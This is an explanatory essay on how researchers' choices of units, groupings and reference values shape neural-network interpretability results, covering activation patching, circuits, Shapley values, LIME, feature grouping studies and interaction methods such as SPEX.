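# How the structure a researcher imposes on an explanation shapes what it can reveal

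## What every explanation of a neural network assumes

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers little by little until the network does well on examples. The result is usually a system that works, although its developers cannot say how. Interpretability is the branch of research that studies how such systems work. An explanation may be a heat map laid over a photograph, a wiring diagram of a few dozen internal components, or a long list of concepts that a language model represents. Before producing any of these, a researcher decides what to count as a part, how the parts may combine, and what to compare with what. Those decisions limit what the explanation can reveal, and readers easily overlook them because the finished heat map or diagram rarely shows them.

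### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in a way that much of the interpretability work since then has adopted.

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each position in the text has a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts as this vector. Each layer in turn computes something from the running sum and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the network converts the sum into a score for every token that could come next.

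The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, so a name near the beginning of a sentence can affect a prediction at its end. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons, simple elements that each produce one number. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes between input and output.

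The contributions add up inside the residual stream, but later layers respond to the sum non-linearly. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector to the stream at one layer changes the input to every layer after it, and so changes what those layers compute. Several layers on, the result is therefore not the old stream plus that vector, or plus a simple function of it. For the same reason, the combined effect of two heads on the final output can differ from the sum of their separate effects, even though their outputs add in the stream.

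### Three kinds of explanation

Attribution to inputs scores each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, by how much it contributed to one particular output. Many of these methods are additive. They choose a reference input *x′*, perhaps an all-black image, and assign scores that sum to *f(x) − f(x′)*, the difference between the network's output on the real input *x* and its output on the reference.

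A circuit describes the inside of the network. The researcher treats the network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers (or something finer) as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. They then look for a small part of this graph that carries out one behaviour. A common test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". A circuit for this task consists of the components and connections that produce this answer. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it still gives roughly the network's output when they disable everything outside it.

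Researchers turned to dictionary learning because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, provided that only a few concepts are active at once. If so, researchers need to look for directions instead of single neurons. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful.

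### Units, combination and comparison

The three approaches look different, but they all rely on ablation, which means removing something and seeing what changes. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe ablation as common to masking pieces of a prompt, retraining a model without some of its training data, and switching off internal components. To run an ablation, a researcher has to specify which things can be removed, and these are the units of the explanation.

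The units used in an explanation determine what information it leaves out. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an early article about image networks, describes a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the detector applied there. Slicing the cube by position shows where something mattered, but combines everything detected at that spot. Slicing it by detector can show that a floppy-ear detector helped to classify a dog, but not where the ear was. Individual neurons preserve both kinds of information, but there are tens of thousands of them, too many for anyone to read. The article also gives reasons to doubt that pixels are sensible units for a heat map, since a pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and its value changes with brightness.

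Every explanation also assumes a rule for how its units combine. Additive attribution assumes that a sum of separate scores can represent the output. A sparse autoencoder also assumes a sum, but of directions. Circuits allow richer combinations, since a node can do anything with its inputs. But the usual search for a circuit keeps or drops each edge based on that edge's own effect, which reintroduces much of the additive assumption.

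The comparison is perhaps the least visible choice. A researcher who removes part of a running network has to put something in its place, because the later layers need a value there. Zero is the crudest replacement, and it has no special meaning for most activations. The average over many inputs is a little better, but Mueller (2024) describes a case in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* where it fails. If the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, a value the pair never takes.

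A third option, called activation patching, is to insert the activation that the same part had on another input. The choice of that input determines what the experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while using those from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. A component that treats both prompts alike, such as one that registers that the answer is a city, does not show up in the Louvre experiment, however important it is.

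The same problem arises for inputs. A researcher can represent a missing word or blood-pressure reading with a zero, a population average, a draw from the training data, or whatever value the remaining features make likely. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show that replacing a missing feature independently of the others and inferring it from the others agree only when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are. They conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order. The researcher must also choose which output to explain. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes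 explaining the probability of the correct answer from explaining the model's overall error.

### Decomposition, description and validation

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. A researcher first breaks the network into parts, then proposes what each part does, then tests the proposal, for example by predicting what will happen when someone removes the part or forces it to be active. If the test fails, the researcher goes back to improve either the descriptions or the decomposition.

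A bad decomposition can pass undetected through both of the later steps in this cycle. Researchers often describe a part by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. But people find plausible themes even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. In one study the review cites, annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. So a plausible description is poor evidence that the part is real.

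Validation is stricter, but it usually tests the description of a part and assumes the part was chosen correctly. Suppose two heads share a job and the researcher has treated each head as a unit. The description "this head copies names" may correctly predict when the head is active and what it writes, and so pass, without revealing that the head is only half of a larger unit. Or the researcher removes the head, the other one compensates, and the model still copies names, contrary to the prediction. The researcher can't tell from this failure whether the description was wrong or the unit was too small. The natural reaction is to rewrite the description, since that takes an afternoon and a new decomposition may take months.

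In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) sort the whole field by the type of unit each study uses. Earlier surveys grouped studies by method, so they could separate a search for circuits from an attempt to match a network's activations to concepts chosen in advance, even when both used the same units and so had the same basic strengths and weaknesses. Mueller and colleagues argue that the type of unit largely determines which concepts a study can find and which search methods it can use. Whole layers are few and easy to test, but all of the network's information passes through them, so knowing that a layer matters explains little. Neurons and heads can still be enumerated, but most of them do several unrelated jobs. Directions found by training an extra module are easier to interpret and allow finer control, but the module may learn concepts that were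 never in the network. Mueller and colleagues also observe that some popular software libraries make neurons, heads and layers the easiest units to intervene on, which steers researchers towards them.

Neuroscientists have also had difficulty finding a suitable unit of analysis for brains. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the problems that neuroscience and interpretability share, and notes that recording single neurons often fails to show how a system computes.

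### When parts act jointly

How much a wrong choice of units matters depends on how the parts work together. A simple example has two parts, A and B, and an output that is 1 when the network runs normally and 0 when a researcher removes both. Heimersheim and Nanda explain patching with a pair like this, joined either by OR (either part suffices) or by AND (both are needed). The table shows how much the output falls after each removal, with a purely additive pair for comparison.

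| How A and B produce the output | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the two | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows the interaction, which is the loss from removing both parts minus the sum of the losses from removing each part alone. A researcher who tests the parts one at a time gets the first two rows wrong, in opposite directions. When either part is enough, A and B each look useless, so the pair seems to contribute 0 instead of 1. When both are needed, each part seems responsible for the entire output, so the pair seems to contribute 2 instead of 1.

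Distributed computation is a broader idea, in which several of the units a researcher has drawn jointly carry out one function. All three rows are examples of it, including the additive one, where the units don't interact. Dividing credit fairly between the units doesn't distinguish the rows either. Shapley values, which average a unit's added contribution over every possible order of adding the units, are one half for A and one half for B in every row.

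The errors reverse if a researcher starts from a run on an altered input, where the output is 0, and restores one part at a time instead of removing parts from an intact run. Restoring one part brings back the full output if either part suffices, but does nothing if both are needed. The researcher now easily finds the redundant pair, which removal missed, but misses the cooperating pair.

Mueller connects the first row to an old puzzle about causes. Two children throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks strike at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the test "would it have happened without this?" identifies neither as a cause. He expected such redundancy to be common in networks, but conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the strictly simultaneous kind in a large language model. Backup heads are better documented. They take over when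 a researcher removes the head that normally does the job, but they tend to replace only part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect, leaving 0.3 for the experimenter to see, so such heads fall somewhere between the first row and the third.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the Mary-and-John task. They sorted connections into AND, OR and additive ones according to whether each was detected only by removing things from an intact run, only by restoring things to an altered run, or by both methods. Then they cut one or two connections leading into the same component. Cutting two AND connections did about as much damage as cutting one, while cutting two additive connections did considerably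 more damage than cutting one. Cutting a single OR connection did almost nothing, but this partly follows from the sorting, since a connection only counted as OR if removing it had no detectable effect. The functions of the components are stronger evidence. The OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as expected if they can substitute for each other, and the AND connections typically came from components with different functions, as expected if they work together.

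Removing every possible combination of parts would reveal all of this, but twenty parts allow 1,048,575 combinations, and each further part doubles the number. A remedy that takes much less computation is to draw A and B as a single unit. Removing that unit then causes a loss of 1 in every row of the table, which is correct, but a reader can no longer tell from the explanation whether A and B were substitutes, collaborators or two independent contributors.

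## How grouping input features changes their importance scores

When researchers explain a prediction by scoring parts of the input, they routinely group those parts into larger units. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and scoring each one separately would take a lot of computation and produce a list too long to be useful. So they score patches of the photograph, or whole words in a text, or groups of columns in a table. The scores depend, sometimes heavily, on these groupings, which are not part of the network.

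### Shapley values and LIME

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought it into wide use for explaining models, under the name SHAP. The players are now input features. Write *v(S)* for the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present and replacement values stand in for the rest. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

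φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. The last bracket is what *i* adds to that set. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The result is therefore the average of what *i* adds over all orders. As in other additive methods, the scores sum to the output minus its reference value.

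*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the other widely used method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For an image, LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into regions, usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It then makes many copies of the image, masks a random selection of regions in each, and runs the network on every copy. For each copy, a string of ones and zeros records which regions were visible. Finally, LIME fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from these strings, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each region's score is its coefficient in this model.

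In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) treat Shapley values and LIME as one family of methods. Both combine the outputs from many ablations using fixed weights, but the weights differ. Both also need a list of features before they can start, and neither has a step that checks the list. In the Shapley formula, the grouping determines *n* and what a member of *S* can be. In LIME, it determines how long the string is and what each digit switches off. Sarpong and Commey organise their survey of attribution methods around five choices, such as the reference input and the meaning of a feature's absence, all of which come after the choice of grouping.

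### Three features and an output of 6

If a model outputs 6 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and 0 otherwise, only the last feature added changes the output. Feature 1 comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 6 × 2/6 = 2, and features 2 and 3 also score 2. Grouping features 1 and 2 into one unit leaves two units and two possible orders. Each unit comes last in one order, so the pair and feature 3 each score 3. Grouping therefore raises feature 3's score from 2 to 3, although the model and the input are the same.

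The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977, starts from a given grouping and divides each group's score among its members. It averages only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. If features 1 and 2 are grouped, there are four such orders: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 3 comes last in two of them and features 1 and 2 in one each, so features 1, 2 and 3 score 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

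| Grouping | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 together | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 together | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Feature 1's importance score is half of feature 3's, equal to it, or twice as large, depending on how the researcher grouped the features before the analysis.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the general rule that a feature's Shapley score is its full separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. When three features share an interaction worth 6, each gets 2. Merging two of them leaves only two units to share the interaction, so the pair gets 3, compared with the total of 4 its members get when scored separately.

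An interaction that lies wholly inside a group becomes part of the group's score. Suppose the model adds a further 4 whenever features 1 and 2 are both present. The features gain 2 each when scored separately and 4 when scored as a pair, so the total is the same. But the pair's score is now 7, as it would be if feature 1 had produced the extra 4 by itself.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that a group's score equals the sum of its members' single scores if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Real data rarely meet either condition, but the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. In simulations, Jullum and colleagues added products of two features from different groups to linear models, and the group scores still equaled the sums. They matched because the two features share such a product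 equally, and so do their groups. The group scores and the sums differed when the groups were correlated.

LIME's scores change in the same example. If it tries all eight combinations of the three features and weights them equally, each feature gets a coefficient of 1.5. With features 1 and 2 merged, there are four combinations, and the merged pair and feature 3 each get 3. The linear model also fits better, accounting for 67% of the variation in the output with two units, compared with 43% with three. Researchers often take a better fit as a sign of a better explanation, but here the fit improved only because merging put part of the interaction inside a single unit.

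### Scanned documents and a hidden shortcut

A 2019 case study, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, described the segmentation as crucial to LIME's explanations. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much it matters for scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 320,000 pages in 16 categories and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses.

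They kept the network fixed and varied the regions. Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC are superpixel algorithms, which group pixels by colour and position. These algorithms were designed for photographs and tend to produce irregular fragments on a page of text. The alternatives were the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, a plain grid of four by four rectangles, and combinations of boxes and grids.

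Telnoff and colleagues used four measures. Consistency is the rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs with different random masks. Fidelity is the linear model's R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the model accounts for. For insertion, they started from a fully masked page, restored the regions from the highest score to the lowest, and took the area under the curve of the network's confidence. For deletion, they masked the regions in the same order and took the same area, so a lower number is better. The table gives the average of each measure for six of the nine segmentations.

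| Regions | Consistency | Fidelity | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

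Text boxes did best on insertion and deletion and came close to the best on the other two measures. However, the grid of sixteen rectangles gave the most consistent explanations, even though its lines are placed regardless of what is printed on the page. This is probably because LIME has only sixteen coefficients to estimate, and a few thousand masked copies are plenty for that. Consistency fell as the number of regions rose, and with the finest grid it dropped below that of SLIC, even though the text boxes were still intact. A stable explanation therefore shows that LIME had enough samples for the number of regions, but it is little evidence that the regions were the right ones.

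Fidelity is also an unreliable guide. The segmentation with the highest fidelity, text boxes plus a single region for everything else, had the worst deletion score and a poor insertion score. Insertion and deletion have a weakness too, because they test each segmentation with its own regions, and the size and number of those regions probably affect the scores. The two measures also give conflicting results for Quickshift, which did worse than the grid on insertion but better on deletion.

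The dataset is flawed because many of its scans carry an identification code specific to the document's category. Earlier studies cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks rely on these codes for between 25% and 50% of their predictions and lose substantial accuracy when the codes are covered. Standard LIME explanations had failed to reveal this reliance. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 images by hand. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels as regions, LIME ranked the code among the top five in only 5 of those 15 images. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71.

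The network and its reliance on the code were the same in both analyses. But a code takes up very little of the page, and SLIC tends to merge it with the surrounding paper, so the score belongs to a mostly blank patch. An auditor who looked at the five highest-scoring superpixels would have missed the shortcut in two thirds of these cases.

The sample is only 15 images, and the comparison somewhat favors text boxes. Text boxes succeeded on all 15, and there is no count of images where SLIC ranked a code highly and text boxes did not. Text boxes also suit this shortcut because the code is text. If the network had relied on a stain or a punched hole, an explanation limited to text boxes would have had no region to assign the score to.

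### Grouping the values of one feature

Analysts of tabular data often group values as well as features, for example by replacing exact ages with age ranges. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects explanations of a model that predicts income from US census data. For one person, age had a SHAP score of 0.99 and was the most important feature. They then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range, without changing the model. The score fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place.

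Hwang and colleagues explain the effect with an imaginary loan applicant aged 30. An age of 30 may be unusual among a lender's customers, so it stands out against the comparison data, whereas "under 50" is typical and does not. Merging categories can have a similar effect. On a second task, predicting public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, again with the model unchanged. A company could exploit this to hide discrimination from an auditor. Hwang and colleagues showed that an optimiser can choose age ranges that push age down the importance ranking, while the explanations still add up to the model's actual decision for at least 88% of people.

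SHAP and LIME usually work from random samples, so their scores vary slightly between runs even with the same inputs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested whether binning changes the scores more than this noise does. He trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict income from census data, and froze it. He then sorted age into 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

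LIME was noisier than KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that Patel used. Between two runs on unchanged data, the score for age typically moved by 0.44% of the total of all scores under LIME and by 0.09% under KernelSHAP. The table shows how far binning moved the score for age, as a multiple of each method's noise in its original units.

| Bins for age | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
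| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

SHAP's scores moved by more than the noise in all six cases, and LIME's did in two. A multiple below 1 means that someone who ran LIME once on each version couldn't have told the effect of binning from chance. It doesn't mean that binning had no effect, because Patel reused the same random draws before and after.

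LIME is not necessarily the more robust method. A linear model fitted across several bins may smooth over the steps between them, or LIME's noise may hide a real effect. Shapley values must add up to the change in the model's output, so they must change when the output does. LIME's usual settings sort every numerical feature into quartiles before fitting. Patel had to switch this off because LIME would otherwise have binned the ages in his control condition too.

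Part of the change in SHAP's scores is a correct response to a different input rather than an artefact of the method. Patel showed that, for KernelSHAP, binning age before it enters a frozen model is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against comparison data with rounded ages. But the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had an unusually large change in their SHAP score for age and no change of class.

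Binning also barely changed the order of the features. The median rank correlation before and after binning never fell below 0.979, and the top three features were typically the same. A reader who only wanted to know the top features would have noticed no change, but one who used the sizes of the scores to judge how much age mattered could have reached a different conclusion. Patel tested one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the exact multiples will not carry over to other settings.

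### When groups improve the scores

Scoring features one at a time isn't neutral either, because somebody also chose how to divide the data into columns. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) shows that scores for single columns can depend on arbitrary details of record keeping.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. One column counts payments less than three months late, another counts payments more than three months late, and a third holds something else. One client has 0, 40 and 20 in these columns. Either the 40 or the 20 is enough to move the output from about 0 to about 1, so the second and third columns share the credit and score ½ each. If the bank replaces the first column with the total number of late payments, the client's record becomes 40, 40 and 20. Chen and colleagues rewrite the model so that it gives every client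 the same prediction as before. Any one of the three columns is now enough to move the output to 1, so each scores ⅓, and the combined score of the two late-payment columns rises from ½ to ⅔.

If the two late-payment columns form one unit, that unit scores ½ under both systems. Grouping also avoids running the model on an impossible client. To score the columns separately under the second system, the Shapley formula requires the model's output for a client with 40 seriously late payments but no late payments in total.

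Lin and colleagues proved that removal-based methods give identical scores to two models that compute the same function. This result doesn't apply to the bank's two models, because they take different columns as input and so are different functions, even though they make the same prediction for every client.

In another example from Chen and colleagues, a client has three payments of each kind, and then the shorter delays become longer ones. This makes the client a worse risk, but the summed Shapley values for late payments fall from 1.25 to 1.00, while the group's score stays at about 1.00. They recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit if there is no single reasonable way to record them, which applies to late payments of different lengths but not to late payments and income.

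Grouping also makes Shapley values faster to compute, since going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than ten trillion. Jullum and colleagues also point out that Shapley values for individual features split the joint contribution of closely related features into many small scores, each of which looks negligible. For a car insurance model, they merged 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. For a driver with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, track record clearly raised the predicted chance of a claim.

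All of these advantages depend on well-chosen groups, as Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue for photographs in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. Current SHAP software can compute Owen values for images, but it divides them into rectangles, which cut through objects. SLIC superpixels can join unrelated things of similar colour. O-Shap starts with patches enclosed by visible edges and repeatedly merges neighbouring patches that produce similar network outputs when each is shown alone. This produces a hierarchy in which, for example, the parts of a car are grouped under the car.

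Zhou and colleagues want this hierarchy to meet a consistency condition. If a patch alone is enough for the network to recognise a dog, every larger patch that contains it should be enough too. Their proof that O-Shap meets the condition assumes that the output for a merged patch is about the average of the outputs for its parts. This rules out strong interactions between patches, even though the researchers use groups mainly because of joint effects. The assumption fails in the three-feature example, where each feature alone gives 0 and all three together give 6.

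The experimental results are mixed. On one set of photographs, O-Shap's heat maps matched the outlines of the objects better than ordinary SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28), but they did worse on a measure based on the boxes around the objects (0.47 against 0.61). Both measures reward an explanation for highlighting the object, so an accurate explanation would score low if the network recognised boats by the water around them. Zhou and colleagues compare their segmentation with rectangles and SLIC only through example heat maps, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement comes from better groups.

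Jullum and colleagues say that "there is no gold standard for grouping features", and suggest explaining the same prediction with several different groupings. That would have exposed the identification codes in the scanned documents if one of the groupings had isolated the code. Some model behaviour will not show up under any division into regions. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Because the tone is a property of the whole picture, hiding individual regions will not reveal that the model depends on it.

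## What additive scores miss when features act together

However a researcher groups the input into features, a list of separate scores fully describes the model only if the features' effects add up. For any set of features, the output must equal the reference output plus the scores of the features in that set. Shapley values guarantee this only when every feature is present. The additive assumption is that it also holds, at least roughly, for all other sets, but this can fail even in a model with two features.

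### Two features that only work together

Suppose a model multiplies two binary features, so that its output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Give the features any scores *a* and *b*, and predict the output for each of the four subsets by adding the scores of the features in it. The error is 0 for the empty set, |a| and |b| for the single features, and |1 − a − b| for the pair. The absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values, so

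|a| + |b| + |1 − a − b| ≥ |a + b + (1 − a − b)| = 1

The total error is therefore at least 1 for any choice of scores. The Shapley values, ½ and ½, reach this minimum, but so do scores of 0 and 0, which give neither feature any importance. A single score of 1 for the pair, counted only when both features are present, predicts all four outputs exactly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls this total the insertion error and examines how small separate scores can make it in larger models. For a single product, the smallest total error is never more than 1, however many features it has, because scores of zero are wrong only for the full set. The paper's theorem therefore concerns a sum of two products that share some features. The smallest example is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. The best scores, 0, 1 and 0, have a total error of 2 over the eight subsets. The Shapley values, ½, 1 and ½, have a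 total error of 4, the same as scoring every feature zero.

For larger versions, You et al. divide the features into three equal sets, let the two products share the middle set, and use linear programming to compute a lower bound on the error. From results for up to 20 features, they conjecture that the minimum error grows exponentially with the number of features.

They also define a deletion error, which compares the drop in output after removing some features with the sum of those features' scores. Even a single product of features produces this error. Removing any one feature loses the whole output of 1, which suggests a score of 1 for each, but removing two features also loses only 1, while their scores add up to 2. For an even number of features, the smallest total error that any scores can achieve across all subsets is the number of ways to choose half of the features, minus one. That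 is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty.

These totals grow mainly because the number of subsets grows. The deletion error averaged over all subsets is about 0.18 for twenty features, compared with 0.25 for two. For the two overlapping products with 18 features, setting every score to zero gives a total insertion error of only 128 over 262,144 subsets, because the output is zero for nearly all of them. So separate scores can't be right for every subset, but the theorems don't show that they are badly wrong for a typical one.

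You et al. also prove that if a model is a sum of *m* terms, each of which multiplies together the features of one group, then *m* group scores are enough to reduce both insertion and deletion error to zero. The groups may overlap, as {1, 2} and {2, 3} do in the small example. Any function of which features are present can be written in this form with up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups, so groups only make an explanation simpler if the model needs few of them.

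### Finding the groups

Sum-of-Parts, the method that You and colleagues built on these results, converts an existing network into one whose output is a weighted sum of predictions from groups of features. For each input, an attention module produces up to 20 sets of scores for the features, which are image patches or words. The highest-scoring 20% of features in each set form a group. The original network, with its weights frozen, makes a prediction from each group with all other features blanked out. A second attention module then weights the predictions, often at exactly zero, and adds them up. Training uses only the correct answers, so nobody has to label the groups.

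On ImageNet photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%. The best alternative, which used SHAP to choose the features, had 30.6%, and the original network had 9.7%. On a reading comprehension task, Sum-of-Parts tied with the best alternative at 36.6%, against 31.8% for the original network. Weiqiu You and colleagues also trained a network to guess the class of a photograph from the shapes of the groups alone. It did no better than chance, so the shapes alone do not reveal the class.

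The comparison somewhat favors Sum-of-Parts, because the alternatives based on SHAP and similar methods used a single group containing a fifth of the image, while Sum-of-Parts could combine several such groups. Its error was six percentage points higher with two groups than with five, and using more than five made little difference. The explanation also describes the converted network, which makes almost three times as many mistakes on photographs as the original. It does not show how the features inside a group work together, because the original network processes each group in its usual way.

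*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) instead derives the groups from interactions in the model, without training a new one. The algorithm tests whether one feature interacts with all the others taken together. If so, it splits the others into halves and tests each half, repeating this until it has found the individual features that interact with the first. It then merges them with the first feature and tests the merged group against the rest. For the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with every feature at 1 and a reference of 0, the Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1, while Shapley Sets gives 1 to X₁ and 2 to the pair. Since there are no interactions between groups, each group's score is also its Shapley value. But the groups can't overlap, so in X₁X₂ + X₂X₃ all three features end up in one group. In a network where every feature interacts a little with the others, the whole input would become one group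 unless the researcher set a threshold below which interactions are ignored.

### A coefficient for every subset

A researcher can also avoid choosing groups and give every subset of features its own coefficient. One way to do this is the Fourier expansion. With *v(S)* again standing for the output when only the features in *S* are present, it is

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets *T*. The coefficient F(T) has a plus sign if *S* and *T* have an even number of features in common, and a minus sign if they have an odd number. To calculate F(T), one multiplies each output v(S) by the same sign and averages over all subsets *S*. For the product of two features, the only nonzero output is v({1, 2}) = 1, so the pair's coefficient is +¼ and each single feature's is −¼. The table compares this with three other ways in which A and B could produce an output.

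| How A and B produce the output | Constant | A | B | A and B together | Variation due to single features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | +¼ | 67% |
| Either suffices | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | 67% |
| Each adds one half | ½ | −¼ | −¼ | 0 | 100% |
| Exactly one must be present | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ | 0% |

Additive scores cannot distinguish the cases in the first three rows because the single features have the same coefficients in all three. The pair's coefficient differs across these cases.

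Apart from the constant, the squared coefficients add up to the variance of the output over all subsets, and the best additive fit explains only the share that comes from single features. When three features must all be present, the seven non-constant coefficients have the same size, and three of them belong to single features. The best additive fit therefore explains 3/7 of the variance, which is the 43% that LIME's linear model reached in the earlier three-feature example. With ten such features, it would explain about 1%.

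Researchers have proposed many interaction indices, which score sets of features. Most are simple combinations of Fourier coefficients. For example, the Banzhaf interaction index of a set *T* is (−2)^|T| × F(T), where F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of *T*. For a pair of features, the index is +1 when both are needed and −1 when either suffices. Removing parts from a running network gives the opposite signs, because the index measures the effect of adding features.

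### SPEX and ProxySPEX

With 100 features, there are about 79 million subsets of up to five features, too many to test one by one. Software for computing interaction indices has usually been limited to around 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to inputs of about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few coefficients are large.

SPEX first chooses three random families of 256 masks, where each mask is a pattern of features to hide. The outputs from each family yield 256 sums, and each sum combines a huge number of Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

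SPEX identifies which subset a large coefficient belongs to by repeating each family of masks, each time switching a different set of features between hidden and visible in every mask. The coefficient changes sign if its subset contains an odd number of the switched features. With 1,000 features, about 50 well-chosen sets produce a pattern of signs that identifies any subset of up to five features. Noise from the smaller coefficients will make some signs wrong, so SPEX takes its sets from an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver recover a damaged message.

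Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it. This often reveals another coefficient, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more. The coefficients then form a simplified model, from which a researcher can calculate Shapley values or interaction indices.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of variation predicted, over 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX improved on additive methods by up to 20%. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identified their combination as positive. On questions about Wikipedia articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than other interaction methods.

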